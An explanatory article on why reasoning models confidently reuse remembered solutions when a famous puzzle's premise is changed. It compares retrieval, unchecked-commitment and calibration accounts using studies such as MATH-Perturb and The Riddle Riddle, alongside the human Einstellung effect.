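# Why reasoning models can follow a remembered solution confidently after the premise of a problem has changed

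## What happens when a familiar problem is altered

Reasoning models are AI systems that write out many intermediate steps before they answer. They do very well on famous puzzles and textbook problems, but they can fail when someone changes one condition and leaves the rest of the wording alone. The model may still give the well-known solution with no sign of doubt, even when the change makes the correct answer obvious. Researchers have documented this failure in many models but still disagree about its cause.

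### The chameleon puzzle

In one well-known puzzle, 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons live on an island. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can all of them ever be the same colour?

The 45 chameleons cannot all become the same colour, and the proof uses remainders after division by 3. The three colours start with 13, 15 and 17 chameleons, which leave remainders of 1, 0 and 2. Each meeting takes one away from two of the counts and adds two to the third. Adding two has the same effect on a remainder as taking away one, because the two results differ by 3. So every meeting lowers all three remainders by one, with 0 going round to 2, and the remainders stay different from each other. If all the chameleons shared a colour, the counts would be 45, 0 and 0, and all three remainders would be 0, so no series of meetings can produce that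 result.

If the 13 is changed to 15, the island has 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and the answer is easy to see. Each purple chameleon meets a different yellow one, and after these fifteen meetings all 47 chameleons are maroon.

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) gave this altered version to the December 2024 release of o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI. o1 still built the remainder argument. It defined S as the number of purple chameleons plus twice the number of yellow ones, and checked that no meeting changes the remainder when S is divided by 3. S starts at 45, which leaves remainder 0. An all-purple island would give remainder 2 and an all-yellow island 1, but an all-maroon island would also give 0, so o1 concluded that the chameleons can all turn maroon.

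The "yes" is right, but o1's argument does not prove it. o1 correctly used a quantity that never changes to rule out purple and yellow, but such a quantity cannot prove that the remaining outcome is reachable. For example, three purple chameleons on their own have S = 3, and three yellow ones have S = 6. Both leave remainder 0, yet the purple ones can never turn yellow, because no two chameleons of different colours are there to meet. The proof also needed the pairing of purple with yellow, which o1 never mentioned.

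A grader who checked only final answers would have marked o1 right and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrong, although both used the same unnecessary method on the same altered puzzle. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model without the long-reasoning training, answered "no" because at the end it gave an all-maroon island a remainder of 1, when the correct remainder for 47 is 2. Accuracy alone therefore misses some cases in which a model falls back on a remembered solution, and someone has to read the solutions to find them.

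o1 did at least run the old method on the new numbers. Its answer to another altered puzzle stayed closer to the original. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, a former student activist, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The first is more likely, since two things together can never be more probable than one of them alone. Malek and colleagues added to the description that Linda is active in the feminist movement, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the movement. The text now states the second outright. o1 explained the classic puzzle, recited the rule about combined events, and chose the bank teller.

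### How these models produce their answers

A language model is a program that does next-token prediction, which means it takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, by adjusting its internal numbers to make each token that actually came next a little more probable. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. Malek and colleagues chose puzzles that are common on the internet and whose solutions the models could readily produce, so the training text very probably included the chameleon puzzle together with its remainder proof.

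A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the text a model writes between the question and the answer. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can build on intermediate results. The trace may or may not reflect how the model reached its answer. OpenAI hid o1's raw traces from users, so the remainder argument above comes from the explanation in o1's answer.

Developers turn a language model into a reasoning model by training it further to write long chains of thought. Much of this training is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and the training procedure raises the probability of the attempts that ended correctly. In its simplest form, this procedure ignores the steps and rewards only the final answer, so a solution like o1's to the altered chameleon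 puzzle would earn the full reward.

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one shot in May 2026. A general inability to do mathematics is therefore a poor explanation for the mistakes models make on altered puzzles, at least for the strongest models.

### Kinds of change

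Studies have altered familiar problems in quite different ways, and the size of an edit matters less than its effect on the original method. In the chameleon puzzle, changing the number of purple chameleons from 13 to 16 leaves the remainders after division by 3 at 1, 0 and 2, so the old proof still works. Changing it to 15 instead makes the remainders 0, 0 and 2, and the proof no longer applies.

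The mildest change swaps numbers or names and leaves the method intact. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) did this to 100 questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and reported statistically significant differences in score for nearly all the models it covered. Critics objected to the statistical test. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) also examines the possibility that scores differed because the new versions contain larger numbers. *GSM-SEM* (2026) found that accuracy tended to fall as the meaning of a question moved further from the original, even where the numbers and the computation stayed the same. Such drops suggest that a model depends on familiar material, but they cannot show it applying the wrong method, because the original method is still correct.

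Other changes make the old method invalid, so the problem needs a new and often harder one. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, measured this effect separately from the milder one. They took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, and wrote two versions of each, one that kept the original method valid and one that broke it. Both versions had new answers, and the edits were as small as the researchers could make them. OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1, solved 94.3% of the originals, 95.0% of the versions that kept the method and 78.5% of the versions that broke it.

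In one of their examples, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The chance that the three sit in consecutive seats is 10 in 120, or 1/12, because there are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 runs of three neighbours. In the altered problem, the three present in a fixed order, and the question asks for the chance that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must therefore sit between the other two. Only 20 of the 720 possible orderings qualify, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, got the altered problem right in half of 20 attempts, but it sometimes reduced the new condition to the old one and answered 1/12.

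The fall from 95.0% to 78.5% is hard to interpret on its own, because the versions where the original method fails are also harder. Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed about 40% of them to memorisation. The sample is small and the classification is a judgement call, but the result suggests that difficulty accounts for a good part of the drop.

Difficulty doesn't explain the failure when the change makes the old method unnecessary, as with the altered chameleons. Another problem has 100 closed lockers and 100 people. The first person opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third changes the state of every third one, and so on. Each locker changes state once for every divisor of its number. Only square numbers have an odd number of divisors, so 10 lockers end up open. In the altered version, the process stops after the second person, which leaves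 50 open, but Google's Gemini answered 10 to both. The people who wrote these alterations were told to try again if large models solved a draft, so their examples prove that the failure exists but tend to overstate how common it is.

Other studies have found the same thing. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reports performance losses of more than 50% when the conditions of simple Chinese-language problems were subtly changed. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, in which the number of rabbits normally grows each month in a famous sequence, but here the starting pair is "permanently infertile". An ordinary language model answered that the population stays constant. A reasoning model dismissed the literal reading as trivial, assumed the rabbits were only temporarily infertile and went back to the famous sequence. Some of the altered problems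 in that collection had more than one plausible answer, so its makers had to add instructions such as to find the simplest valid solution. Any study that simplifies a puzzle risks this ambiguity, because a strange question can make readers wonder what the questioner wanted.

Sometimes the deciding constraint is unstated. Suppose someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The usual advice for short trips is to walk, but the car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned. The question contains no altered phrase for a model to overlook, and the model has to infer the constraint from what a car wash is for. A wrong answer may therefore show a gap in everyday inference rather than attachment to a remembered solution.

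A last group of studies adds irrelevant text without changing the premise. People often cite these results alongside those from altered puzzles, but they measure distraction, and the effect has shrunk in stronger models. In earlier work on GSM8K questions, a single added clause cut accuracy by up to 65%. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) contrasts that result with its own tests on the same 100 questions that *GSM-Symbolic* used, where only the small model GPT-4o-mini collapsed when irrelevant text was added.

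### The human precedent

People do something similar. In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins showed that after a few minutes of practice with one method, people can fail to notice a simpler one. This tendency is called the Einstellung effect, after the German word he used, which roughly means a set or attitude of mind.

His participants had to measure out water with three jars. Suppose the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the goal is 100. You fill the second jar, then pour off enough to fill the first jar once and the third twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). After several practice items with this solution, participants got a critical item, such as measuring 18 units with jars of 15, 39 and 3. The practised method works here (39 − 15 − 3 − 3 = 18), but so does adding the first and third jars (15 + 3 = 18). *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (Shulman, 1951) reports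 that in one group of college freshmen, 77% of the solutions to the first two critical items used the practised method.

That figure is less damning than it looks because, as Shulman pointed out, someone who has the long method ready can finish a critical item in seconds and might lose time by looking for a shortcut. The "extinction" item, on which the practised method fails, is a better parallel to the altered problems above. *Mind the Trap*, a later study that adapted Luchins's problems, used one with jars of 14, 39 and 8 and a goal of 6. The long method gives 39 − 14 − 8 − 8 = 9, but the correct answer is 14 − 8. According to Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, many of Luchins's participants declared their extinction item insoluble, while a control group that met it without any practice solved it quickly.

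The more people practice a method, the more likely they are to fail on a problem that needs a different one. In *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) gave 81 students between 0 and 40 practice items, then tested them on an "extinction" item, which the practiced method can't solve. Without practice, 95% solved it, compared with 43% after 40 practice items. Across all groups 83% solved it, so most people do drop a method once it stops working.

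Expertise only partly protects people from fixating on a familiar solution. Bilalić and colleagues gave strong chess players a position with a famous five-move checkmate and a less familiar one in three moves, and asked for the shortest win. No player at Candidate Master level, well above the average tournament player, found the three-move win. When the experimenters moved one piece so that the famous mate no longer worked, all of them found it. Eye tracking of a second group showed that the players kept looking at the squares of the familiar solution while they said they were searching for another. The effect weakens when the familiar idea is bad. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) reports that when the familiar move was a blunder, all of the experts and most of the novices avoided it. o1's answer about Linda is closer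 to playing the blunder than to missing the shorter mate.

The comparison with people is most useful for designing experiments. Luchins could show that the extinction item was easy in itself because his control group had never practised the long method. Researchers can't create the same control for a finished model, because they can't remove a famous puzzle from its training. The nearest substitute is to disguise the altered puzzle by keeping its logic but changing the setting and wording.

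The comparison is a weak basis for claims about mechanism because Luchins's participants acquired their habit during the session, whereas a model's familiarity with a puzzle comes from training. In *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) tried to induce a habit within the prompt. They showed three ordinary language models sums that needed a longer method, followed by sums with a shortcut, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?. They found little sign of a habit, as the earlier examples did not change the number of steps in the solutions. However, the test used six problems per condition and no reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an effect. Huang and colleagues did find that putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt could mislead models on the altered version, where the original method no longer works.

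### Four explanations

This behavior has four main explanations, and more than one may be true. On the retrieval account, familiar wording makes the familiar solution the most probable continuation, so the model writes it. On the unchecked-commitment account, the model picks a method early, relies on it too heavily and uses its later steps to support it. On the training account, training for long reasoning makes models more likely to stick to standard solution routes. On the charitable-reading account, the model treats the change as a mistake and answers the question the user seems to have meant.

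## The view that the model completes a familiar pattern

The retrieval account is based on the fact that language models first learn to continue text. In one popular riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. This is possible because his horse is named Sunday. If he rides out on Monday instead, there is nothing to explain. On this account, a model that still brings up the horse is completing the original riddle rather than answering the changed one.

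### How a familiar opening leads to a familiar solution

The training text probably contains many slightly different copies of a popular riddle, nearly all followed by the same answer. In another version the cowboy arrives on a Friday and stays for three days, but the answer is still the horse's name. A model that predicts the answer well across such copies has in effect learned that the day and the length of the stay hardly matter. If someone then changes the last "Sunday" to "Monday", every other word still makes the horse answer more likely, and the model has had little training on examples where one word should outweigh the rest.

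Next-token prediction doesn't make this mistake inevitable. A model that had learned why the horse's name solves the riddle would predict a different answer after "Monday". The retrieval account is a claim about what models usually learn from repeated text, so it needs evidence.

Longer solutions bring in a second effect, because each familiar step raises the probability of the next. The probability of a whole solution is a product:

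P(whole solution) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of starting on the familiar ten-step solution to an altered puzzle, and each familiar step makes the next one 99% likely. The chance that it writes all ten steps is 0.6 × 0.99⁹, or about 55%. These numbers are invented, but they show that almost all the uncertainty can be in the first step. After that, the model writes the text it would write for the original problem. Published solutions seldom express doubt, which would explain why the model's version also sounds confident.

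Text already in the prompt can change a model's answers. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), adding a false statement to the prompt cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, from 79.4% to 22.4% on one set of questions. Accuracy also fell, though by less, when the added statement was true, and it fell even when the added text was the answer the model had given on its own.

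### Early evidence from ciphers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues proposed a version of this account in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), before reasoning models existed. They predicted that models trained to continue internet text would do better on common tasks and on probable answers, even in tasks where probability should make no difference. One of their tests was a shift cipher, which replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 12 is no harder to undo than a shift of 13, but 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text.

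GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence containing the words "not exactly planned from the beginning" when each letter had been shifted 13 places in the alphabet. When the shift was 12, it wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Overall, it decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13% when the answer was improbable.

Arithmetic showed the same pattern. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When McCoy and colleagues asked it to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. This error is a little different from the ones on altered puzzles, because GPT-4 didn't fall back on the familiar formula, which would have given 622.4. It tried the unfamiliar calculation and got it wrong. The example therefore shows that rare tasks are harder for the model, which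 is a weaker claim than the retrieval account.

Work on ciphers also shows that memory and reasoning can operate together. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 decode single words one letter at a time. Accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, as one would expect if the models were relying on memory. GPT-4's accuracy also ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the correct word was. But accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, then recovered between 20 and 25, where counting forwards takes fewer steps than counting backwards. Recitation alone would not make accuracy depend on the number of steps in this way. Prabhakar and colleagues concluded that the models were doing a noisy kind of reasoning, with memory and probability both affecting the result.

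These effects were weaker in the first reasoning model but did not disappear. A follow-up study, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested an early version of o1. Earlier models had struggled with the rare task of forming acronyms from the second letters of words, but o1 did this almost as well as it formed them from the first letters (99.9% against 100%). On the ciphers, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to write longer hidden chains of thought when the answer was improbable.

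### What a model can remember

A model's "memory" of the puzzle with 100 lockers might be just the answer, "10". It might instead be the text of a worked solution about square numbers and their divisors, or a procedure, such as counting the divisors of each locker's number, which the model could then apply to 500 lockers.

The kind of memory affects what goes wrong. A remembered answer stays the same when the numbers change, while a remembered procedure uses the new numbers and gives a result that would be correct for the familiar problem. o1's solution to the altered chameleon puzzle must have involved at least a procedure, because it calculated the starting value from the new numbers. Gemini's "10" for the altered lockers is harder to classify, since all three kinds of memory would lead to it.

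There is good evidence that some models remember benchmark problems and their answers. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), researchers gave models only the first part of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, correctly answered 63.8% of the problems when it saw only the first 80% of each. Some problems may be guessable at that point, but the missing part often states what to find.

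For ordinary arithmetic, procedures seem to matter more. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the training documents behind the answers of two Cohere models. They used a mathematical approximation called an influence function to estimate how much each document had raised or lowered the probability of an answer. Measuring this exactly would require retraining the model without each document, which is impractical for millions of documents. They ranked 5 million documents for 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions per model.

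For factual questions, Ruis and colleagues found the answer in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For reasoning questions, they found the answer there only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. The influential documents for reasoning questions tended to show how to solve similar problems. When the models calculated the slope of a line, for example, these documents often contained the slope formula or code for it, and the same documents influenced the models' answers to many slope questions.

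Ruis and colleagues describe this as "unlike retrieval", which is fair if it refers to retrieving answers. But their finding doesn't rule out that models misapply a remembered method to an altered puzzle. Their reasoning questions were plain exercises such as (7 − 4) × 7, where no other procedure competes with the right one. They also point out that models can still recite material that appears often enough in training, and famous puzzles are that sort of material. Their sample covered only a small part of the training text, so it could have missed rare documents containing the answers, although many intermediate results appeared in it and had little influence.

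A more detailed method examines single tokens in a chain of thought. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used OLMo 2, an ordinary language model whose training text is open to search. At each token, they checked whether the model gave higher probability to continuations that were more frequent in the training text, using its 20 most probable continuations. They measured frequency in three ways: after the words just before the token, alongside important words in the question, and alongside important words in the answer so far. A strong match between probability and frequency suggests that the model was reproducing patterns from its training text.

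In one example, OLMo 2 had to count how often a fruit appeared in a list and wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". "Appearing 5" is a common phrase in the training text. The match was strong with the preceding words (0.81, where 1 is a perfect match) but close to zero with the question (0.03). The model seems to have completed a common phrase instead of counting.

Li and colleagues found stronger signs of memory in correct steps than in incorrect ones on familiar versions of their tasks. When they made the problems unusual, for instance by writing the numbers in binary, the incorrect steps showed stronger signs of memory. The retrieval account predicts this reversal, because relying on a remembered pattern would help on familiar problems but hurt on unfamiliar ones.

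Their best-known figure is that the words just before the token were the strongest of the three influences in up to 67% of wrong tokens. This does not mean that memory caused 67% of the errors, because one of the three is always the strongest, even if all of them are weak. The scores are also correlations, and Li and colleagues did not change the training text to see whether the errors went away.

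### The Riddle Riddle study

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) examines this failure more closely. The researchers collected 30 riddles from the internet and rewrote each one to remove the trick. In one original, three girls share an umbrella on the way to school and none of them gets wet, because it isn't raining. In the altered version, it is raining and they have three umbrellas. Another original asks how one egg can still be in a basket of six after six people have each taken one. The answer is that the last person took the basket with the egg still in it. In the altered version, only five people take an egg.

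Nine models each answered all 60 riddles ten times, and were asked for one definite answer with a one-sentence explanation. 100 adults each answered three original and three altered riddles on paper, with no time limit. The models got 84.9% of the originals right but only 50.7% of the altered riddles, while the adults got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered riddles right. When the models got an altered riddle wrong, they had looked for a trick in 90.8% of cases.

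In these figures, any answer that makes logical sense counts as correct, including some the researchers had not planned for. When the researchers accepted only the intended answers, people's scores fell to 36.7% and 77.4%, and the models still did much worse on the altered riddles.

The comparison with people is of limited use because the researchers excluded trials in which a participant already knew the riddle. The participants therefore had no remembered answer to mislead them, while the models had very probably seen many of the originals in training. A fairer comparison would use people who know the riddles well, like the chess players who knew the famous checkmate. The study does show that the altered riddles are easy for people who don't know the originals, so difficulty can't explain the models' errors.

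Fascendini and colleagues measured memory directly by giving each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asking it to continue word for word. They chose 40% after a pilot. With 20%, it was often unclear which riddle was meant, and with 60%, much of what remained was a stock ending such as "How is that possible?" All nine models could continue the riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears" almost perfectly, but there were other riddles that none of them could continue.

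The better a model could continue a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. For each standard deviation increase in similarity between the model's continuation and the real text, the odds of a right answer were 1.43 times as high on the original and 0.76 times as high on the altered version. Starting from the average scores, one such increase would raise accuracy on an original from about 85% to 89% and lower accuracy on its altered version from about 51% to 44%.

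This is the study's best evidence for the retrieval account, because the same memory has opposite effects on two nearly identical questions, whereas a general lack of ability would lower both scores. But the effect is much smaller than the 34-point gap between the original and altered riddles. This may be partly because the test measures memory of the riddle's exact wording, and a model could have learned the answer well without being able to reproduce the question.

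The results for individual models, ordered by how many of the originals they could continue almost word for word, show both a pattern and a striking exception:

| Model | Originals continued almost word for word | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
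| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

Apart from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the models that remembered more riddles did worse on the altered ones. The three that could recite 10% or fewer scored above 50%, and the five that could recite more all scored below 50%. Claude Haiku 4.5 beat the larger Claude Opus 4.6 on the altered riddles by more than 20 points.

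Gemini 3.1 Pro remembered as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but answered most of the altered ones correctly, more than Opus did. The gap is even larger when the study adjusts for riddle difficulty, with an estimated accuracy on altered riddles of about 91% for Gemini and 30% for Opus. The study also estimates that Opus looked for a trick in about 78% of the altered riddles and Gemini in about 3%. Remembering a riddle therefore doesn't force a model to give the old answer, and the retrieval account doesn't by itself explain why one model gives it and another doesn't.

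The main limit of the study is that, according to Fascendini and colleagues, none of the models ran in thinking mode, the setting for long chains of thought. The results are mostly about quick answers, so they can't show how often the same models would fail as reasoning models. Gemini 3.1 Pro may be an exception. The study left most settings at their defaults, and according to Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide*, Gemini 3 models think by default. *Gemini が考えています*, a Japanese page of the same documentation, adds that developers can't turn thinking off in Gemini 3 Pro. If Gemini 3.1 Pro was thinking before it answered, its high score may reflect the extra reasoning. Finding out would require a rerun that records how much each model thought.

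The study also doesn't establish what the models were retrieving, because its scoring counted any attempt to find a trick as the same kind of reasoning. A model that recites the line about the horse has remembered an answer, while one that invents a trick for a riddle it has never seen has learned to treat riddles in general as trick questions. Fascendini and colleagues acknowledge that this habit could be rational, since nearly every riddle online contains a trick, but they reply that the models still failed to check whether the one they were given did.

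### Habits that don't come from a famous text

The retrieval account can become too broad to test. A language model always writes a continuation to which it assigns a fairly high probability, so calling an answer "the probable continuation" doesn't explain why the model gave it. The account makes a testable prediction only if it ties the errors to familiar wording. Disguising the altered problem should then make the errors rarer. Some evidence suggests that models also fall into similar habits when there is no famous text to remember, so the account may be incomplete.

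*MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains long conversations that establish a habit and then end with a question that needs a different approach. In one, the earlier turns use addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24 from sets of four numbers. The last set is 4, 1, 1 and 1. Basic arithmetic can't make 24 from these numbers, but 4 factorial (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) equals 24. Google's Gemini 3 Flash found this solution when given the question alone, but kept trying basic arithmetic when the question came after the earlier turns.

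On 350 questions where an earlier method no longer applied, Gemini 3 Flash's average score fell from 71.0 to 44.4 out of 100 when it could see the full conversation. A Qwen model's score fell from 63.2 to 50.9. Another AI model gave the scores, which reflect format, relevance and efficiency as well as correctness.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether long prompts caused the errors. They used questions where the task changes partway through, such as a request for a plain number after many turns that required a strict template. Gemini 3 Flash scored 92.3 with no earlier conversation and 94.4 with a similar conversation that contained no trap. With the trap, it scored 31.1, so length did not cause the drop. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of the conversation, since a person who had just seen several puzzles solved with basic arithmetic might also assume that factorials weren't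 allowed.

This seems to conflict with the small test by Haq and colleagues, who found little sign of a habit and saw accuracy mostly rise when models had seen earlier examples. However, a habit affects accuracy differently in the two tests. In the sums that Haq and colleagues used, the longer method still gives the right answer, so a model can keep using it without losing accuracy. Many of the questions in *MemTrapBench* resemble Luchins's extinction item, where the practised method fails.

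Examples in the prompt can also keep a model from using knowledge it already has. In *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026), models answered science questions with and without worked examples. With examples, they relied more on patterns in those examples, and the share of answers based on scientific knowledge fell by 6 to 20 percentage points in every field tested. The size of the shift was unrelated to how well the original strategy worked. Here the prompt overrode what the models had learned in training, which is the opposite of what happens with the cowboy. In both cases, though, the models chose a method based on cues in the surrounding text, with little regard to whether it would work.

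People make a related mistake about everyday events. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios with two possible endings. In one, soup is on the stove and Ali turns the stove on. Both groups found it easy to say that the soup would get warmer. When the soup was on the table instead, many people and models still said that it would get warmer. Oddly, 79% of people correctly said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew.

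Carelessness doesn't fully explain these errors. When Studdiford and Lupyan gave a second group of people another chance at the questions they had got wrong, the participants tended to repeat their mistakes and even defended them. Some may have assumed that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew, which would make "warmer" a sensible guess about an incomplete story. Even so, a strong everyday association between stoves and hot food is enough to produce the wrong answer, without anyone having memorised a famous text about Ali and the stew.

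Studdiford and Lupyan then examined the models' attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Some heads responded mainly to the objects in a scenario, such as a painting or a mountain. Others responded mainly to the relation that decided the answer, such as north or south. Switching off the object-sensitive heads made the models' answers much less like people's, while switching off the relation-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off heads at random.

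The models thus contained information about the structure of a problem, but their resemblance to people depended more on associations with its content. The strongest models resembled people less, because they avoided many of the common mistakes. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, chose the right ending 90% of the time, compared with 71% for people.

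## The view that the model trusts its first choice of method too much

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro remembered the same number of riddles but performed very differently on the altered ones, so something other than memory must explain the difference. The unchecked-commitment account attributes it to whether a model, after recalling a familiar method, checks that the method applies. Recalling the method is not a mistake in itself, since a problem that looks familiar usually does need the familiar solution.

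o1's solution to the altered chameleon puzzle is a good illustration. The remainder argument was a reasonable thing to try, but o1 treated the lack of an obstacle as a proof. It needed no further mathematics to avoid the mistake, only the question of whether this kind of argument can prove a "yes".

If this view is right, models should settle on a method early and rarely change it in later steps, and their confidence should stay high even when the method is wrong. The last prediction is hard to test because "confidence" can mean several things.

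### Four meanings of "confident"

A model can show confidence in four ways: by giving its answer a high probability, token by token; by stating a high number when asked how sure it is; by giving the same answer every time the question is repeated; or by writing in an assured tone, without a "perhaps" or a "wait". o1's answers about the chameleons and Linda show an assured tone, which tells us little about the other three.

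*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the choice of confidence measure changed which wrong answers counted as highly confident. Wrong answers in competition mathematics stood out on one measure, and wrong answers to legal questions stood out on another.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 80 original puzzles and 20 altered ones, and reports 90% confidence each time. It solves all 80 originals and 10 of the altered puzzles, or 90 out of 100, so its calibration looks perfect. On the altered puzzles alone, however, it is right only 50% of the time. The usual summary measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy. It would be zero for the full set and 40 points for the altered puzzles, so good calibration on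 an ordinary test doesn't rule out severe overconfidence on altered problems.

On ordinary tests, reasoning models' stated confidence tracks their accuracy fairly well. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.94 between the two for five reasoning models, compared with 0.48 for the other models, although models tended to be overconfident on logic questions. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question-answering AI agents, models from six laboratories still gave 72% of 167 wrong answers a confidence of at least 80 out of 100, though the share fell to about 50% under a revised scoring.

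Longer reasoning has mixed effects on confidence. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that, on questions models got wrong at every reasoning setting, calibration error rose by 7 points for OpenAI's o3-mini and 2 points for Claude from the lowest setting to the highest. By contrast, *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that models were better calibrated with long chains of thought than with short ones on problems with several solutions. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that confidence generally fell after a model worked through a problem, but that Claude's calibration on logic questions got worse.

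No published study seems to have measured calibration on famous problems with a changed premise. The nearest is *Caliper* (2026), which compared models' confidence before and after altering questions about cause and effect. Qwen2.5-14B's confidence fell by 0.135 on questions it answered correctly before the alteration but incorrectly after, and by 0.025 on those it still got right. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) made surface changes to French text. When Qwen3-14B was about 46% confident, its accuracy was 51% on the original text and 34% on the heavily edited text, but when it was highly confident, the edits made little difference to its accuracy. Neither result shows that a model stays confident when a remembered method fails, and *Caliper* suggests that its confidence falls.

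### How long a wrong method can last

A simple model shows what the account needs to be true. Let p be the chance that a model starts an altered problem with the recalled method, and r the chance that it catches the error at any given step and switches. To still be using the recalled method after n steps, it must start with it and then fail to catch the error n times in a row:

P(still using the recalled method after n steps) = p(1 − r)ⁿ

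With p set at 80%, the results depend heavily on r. All the numbers here are illustrative.

| Chance of catching the error at each step | Still on the recalled method after 20 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 65% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 78% | 65% |

A long chain of thought helps only if r, the chance per step that the model notices its method is wrong, isn't tiny. At 5%, a long chain almost guarantees that the model notices. At 0.1%, the model is still on the wrong method after 200 steps about two times in three. Halving the chance of staying on the wrong method takes roughly 0.7/r steps, which is 14 steps at 5% and about 690 at 0.1%.

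The retrieval account is mainly about the probability that a model starts with the recalled method (p), and the unchecked-commitment account is about its chance of catching the error at each step (r). Final accuracy alone can't show which account is right. A model that starts with the recalled method 29% of the time and never catches the error fails about as often as one that starts with it 80% of the time and has a 5% chance of catching the error at each of 20 steps.

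The formula assumes that r stays constant, so it may overestimate how often the model abandons a recalled method. Each step that builds on a method might make the model less likely to question it. If r starts at 10% and halves with every step, about 81% of the runs that begin with the recalled method never leave it, however long they continue. The formula also counts an error as caught only if the model acts on it, so a model could express doubt at every other step and still have an r close to zero.

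### Do early choices persist?

That last possibility resembles a finding in *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on interactive CAPTCHAs. These are puzzles meant to tell people from machines, and the models had to solve them by clicking and dragging on a screen. The researchers collected all 293 failed attempts by three open-weight models in one round of tests and used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the wrong belief that decided each failure. One researcher checked the labels for 50 attempts and agreed with 92% of them.

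In 68% of the failed attempts, the wrong belief appeared within the first two steps. The model questioned it at least once in 89.4% of attempts, but gave it up in only 7.5% and switched to the correct belief in 6.5%. Nearly all of those switches came after the screen showed that the puzzle had become impossible to solve. In 58 attempts, the model worked out the correct solution or most of it, but went back to its first belief in 36 of them. In one case, a model correctly calculated where a falling block would land, then submitted the cell it had chosen earlier because it was unsure how far the block would fall.

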